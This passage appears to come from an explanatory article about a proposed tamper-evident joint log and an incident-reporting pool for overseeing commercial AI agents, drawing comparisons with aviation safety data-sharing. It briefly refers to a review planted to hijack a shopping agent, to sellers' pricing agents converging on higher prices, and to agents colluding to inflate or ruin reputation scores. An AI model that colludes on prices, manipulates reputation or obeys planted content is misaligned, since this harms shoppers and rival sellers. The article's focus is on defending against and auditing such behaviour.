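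### A joint log for agents

Reid and colleagues propose a joint log that would leave each company's records where they are. A shared identity system would link every agent to a principal whom other companies can verify. Each company would keep and sign its own segment of the log, covering what its agents did in its systems. The log would also be tamper-evident, so participants could tell if another company had altered a record.

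For the $118 shoe, the company that runs the agent would hold a segment with the request and the page the agent read. The merchant would hold one with the review and the order, if the agreement covered its systems too. Each could send a hash of its segment to the shared log on the day of the purchase. When the shopper complained, an investigator would ask both companies for their segments, check them against the hashes and put the events in order. If the merchant had deleted the planted review from its segment, the investigator would find that the hash no longer matched.

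Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a signature commits a company to a version of events but does not prove that an action happened. If the company leaves out an event before it signs, an investigator can detect the omission only if another company recorded the same event.

The log would repair a broken attribution chain. For patterns across many agents, Reid and colleagues propose a separate system that combines data from all participants into overall measures, such as how often rival sellers' agents raise their prices at the same time. They also want participants to report incidents to each other. Aviation also has separate systems for investigating single cases and finding broader patterns. After a crash, NTSB investigators collect the named records of one flight, which they can demand by law. ASIAS collects anonymous records of millions of flights, under a promise not to judge any one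 airline.

AgentLair wants one pool to do both jobs, with complete histories and a public rating for each agent. Aviation's experience suggests that this would be the hardest kind of pool to fill, because contributors would be supplying evidence against themselves. Reid and colleagues also warn that if reputation scores on the open web come from agents' reports about each other, a group of agents could inflate its own scores or ruin a rival's, and no operator would be responsible for correcting them.

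### Who would run it, and who would join

The joint log depends on an agreement that binds everyone, so it suits a marketplace or a payment scheme better than the open web. A marketplace operator could require signed logs from anyone selling there and suspend an agent when monitoring found a problem. But a marketplace that also sells its own products, as Amazon does, would have the same conflict of interest as any other competitor. A card network could run the identity system, but only for purchases on its cards. Reid and colleagues note that agents built with different vendors' tools may not be able to use the same identity system, and that no institution clearly has the job of connecting them.

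A more workable arrangement might split the roles. Payment networks and marketplaces would set the rules on identity and logging for their own members. A body like MITRE, with no product to sell and no power to punish, would receive only counts and incident reports. That body would need funding. The government pays much of the cost in aviation, but the proposals for agents don't yet include a comparable source of money.

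Small operators would join to get warnings of problems they could never detect from their own few orders. Large ones would need more persuasion. The pool could offer benchmarks only to contributors, which the American credit bureaus were unwilling to do. It could also copy the FAA's waiver, so that an operator might keep its access to a marketplace if it promptly reported a hijacked agent but would lose it if it hid the problem.

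None of these incentives would be enough where companies profit from the problem, as sellers do when their pricing agents settle on a higher price. Reid and colleagues therefore think the shared agreement has to make monitoring compulsory in such cases. Airlines had a shared interest in safety, since they all lose when passengers become afraid to fly, but they also cooperated partly because of government pressure. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and the following year a White House commission told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate by four-fifths within a decade. The airlines had worked with the regulator towards that target for ten years by the time they started pooling their data.
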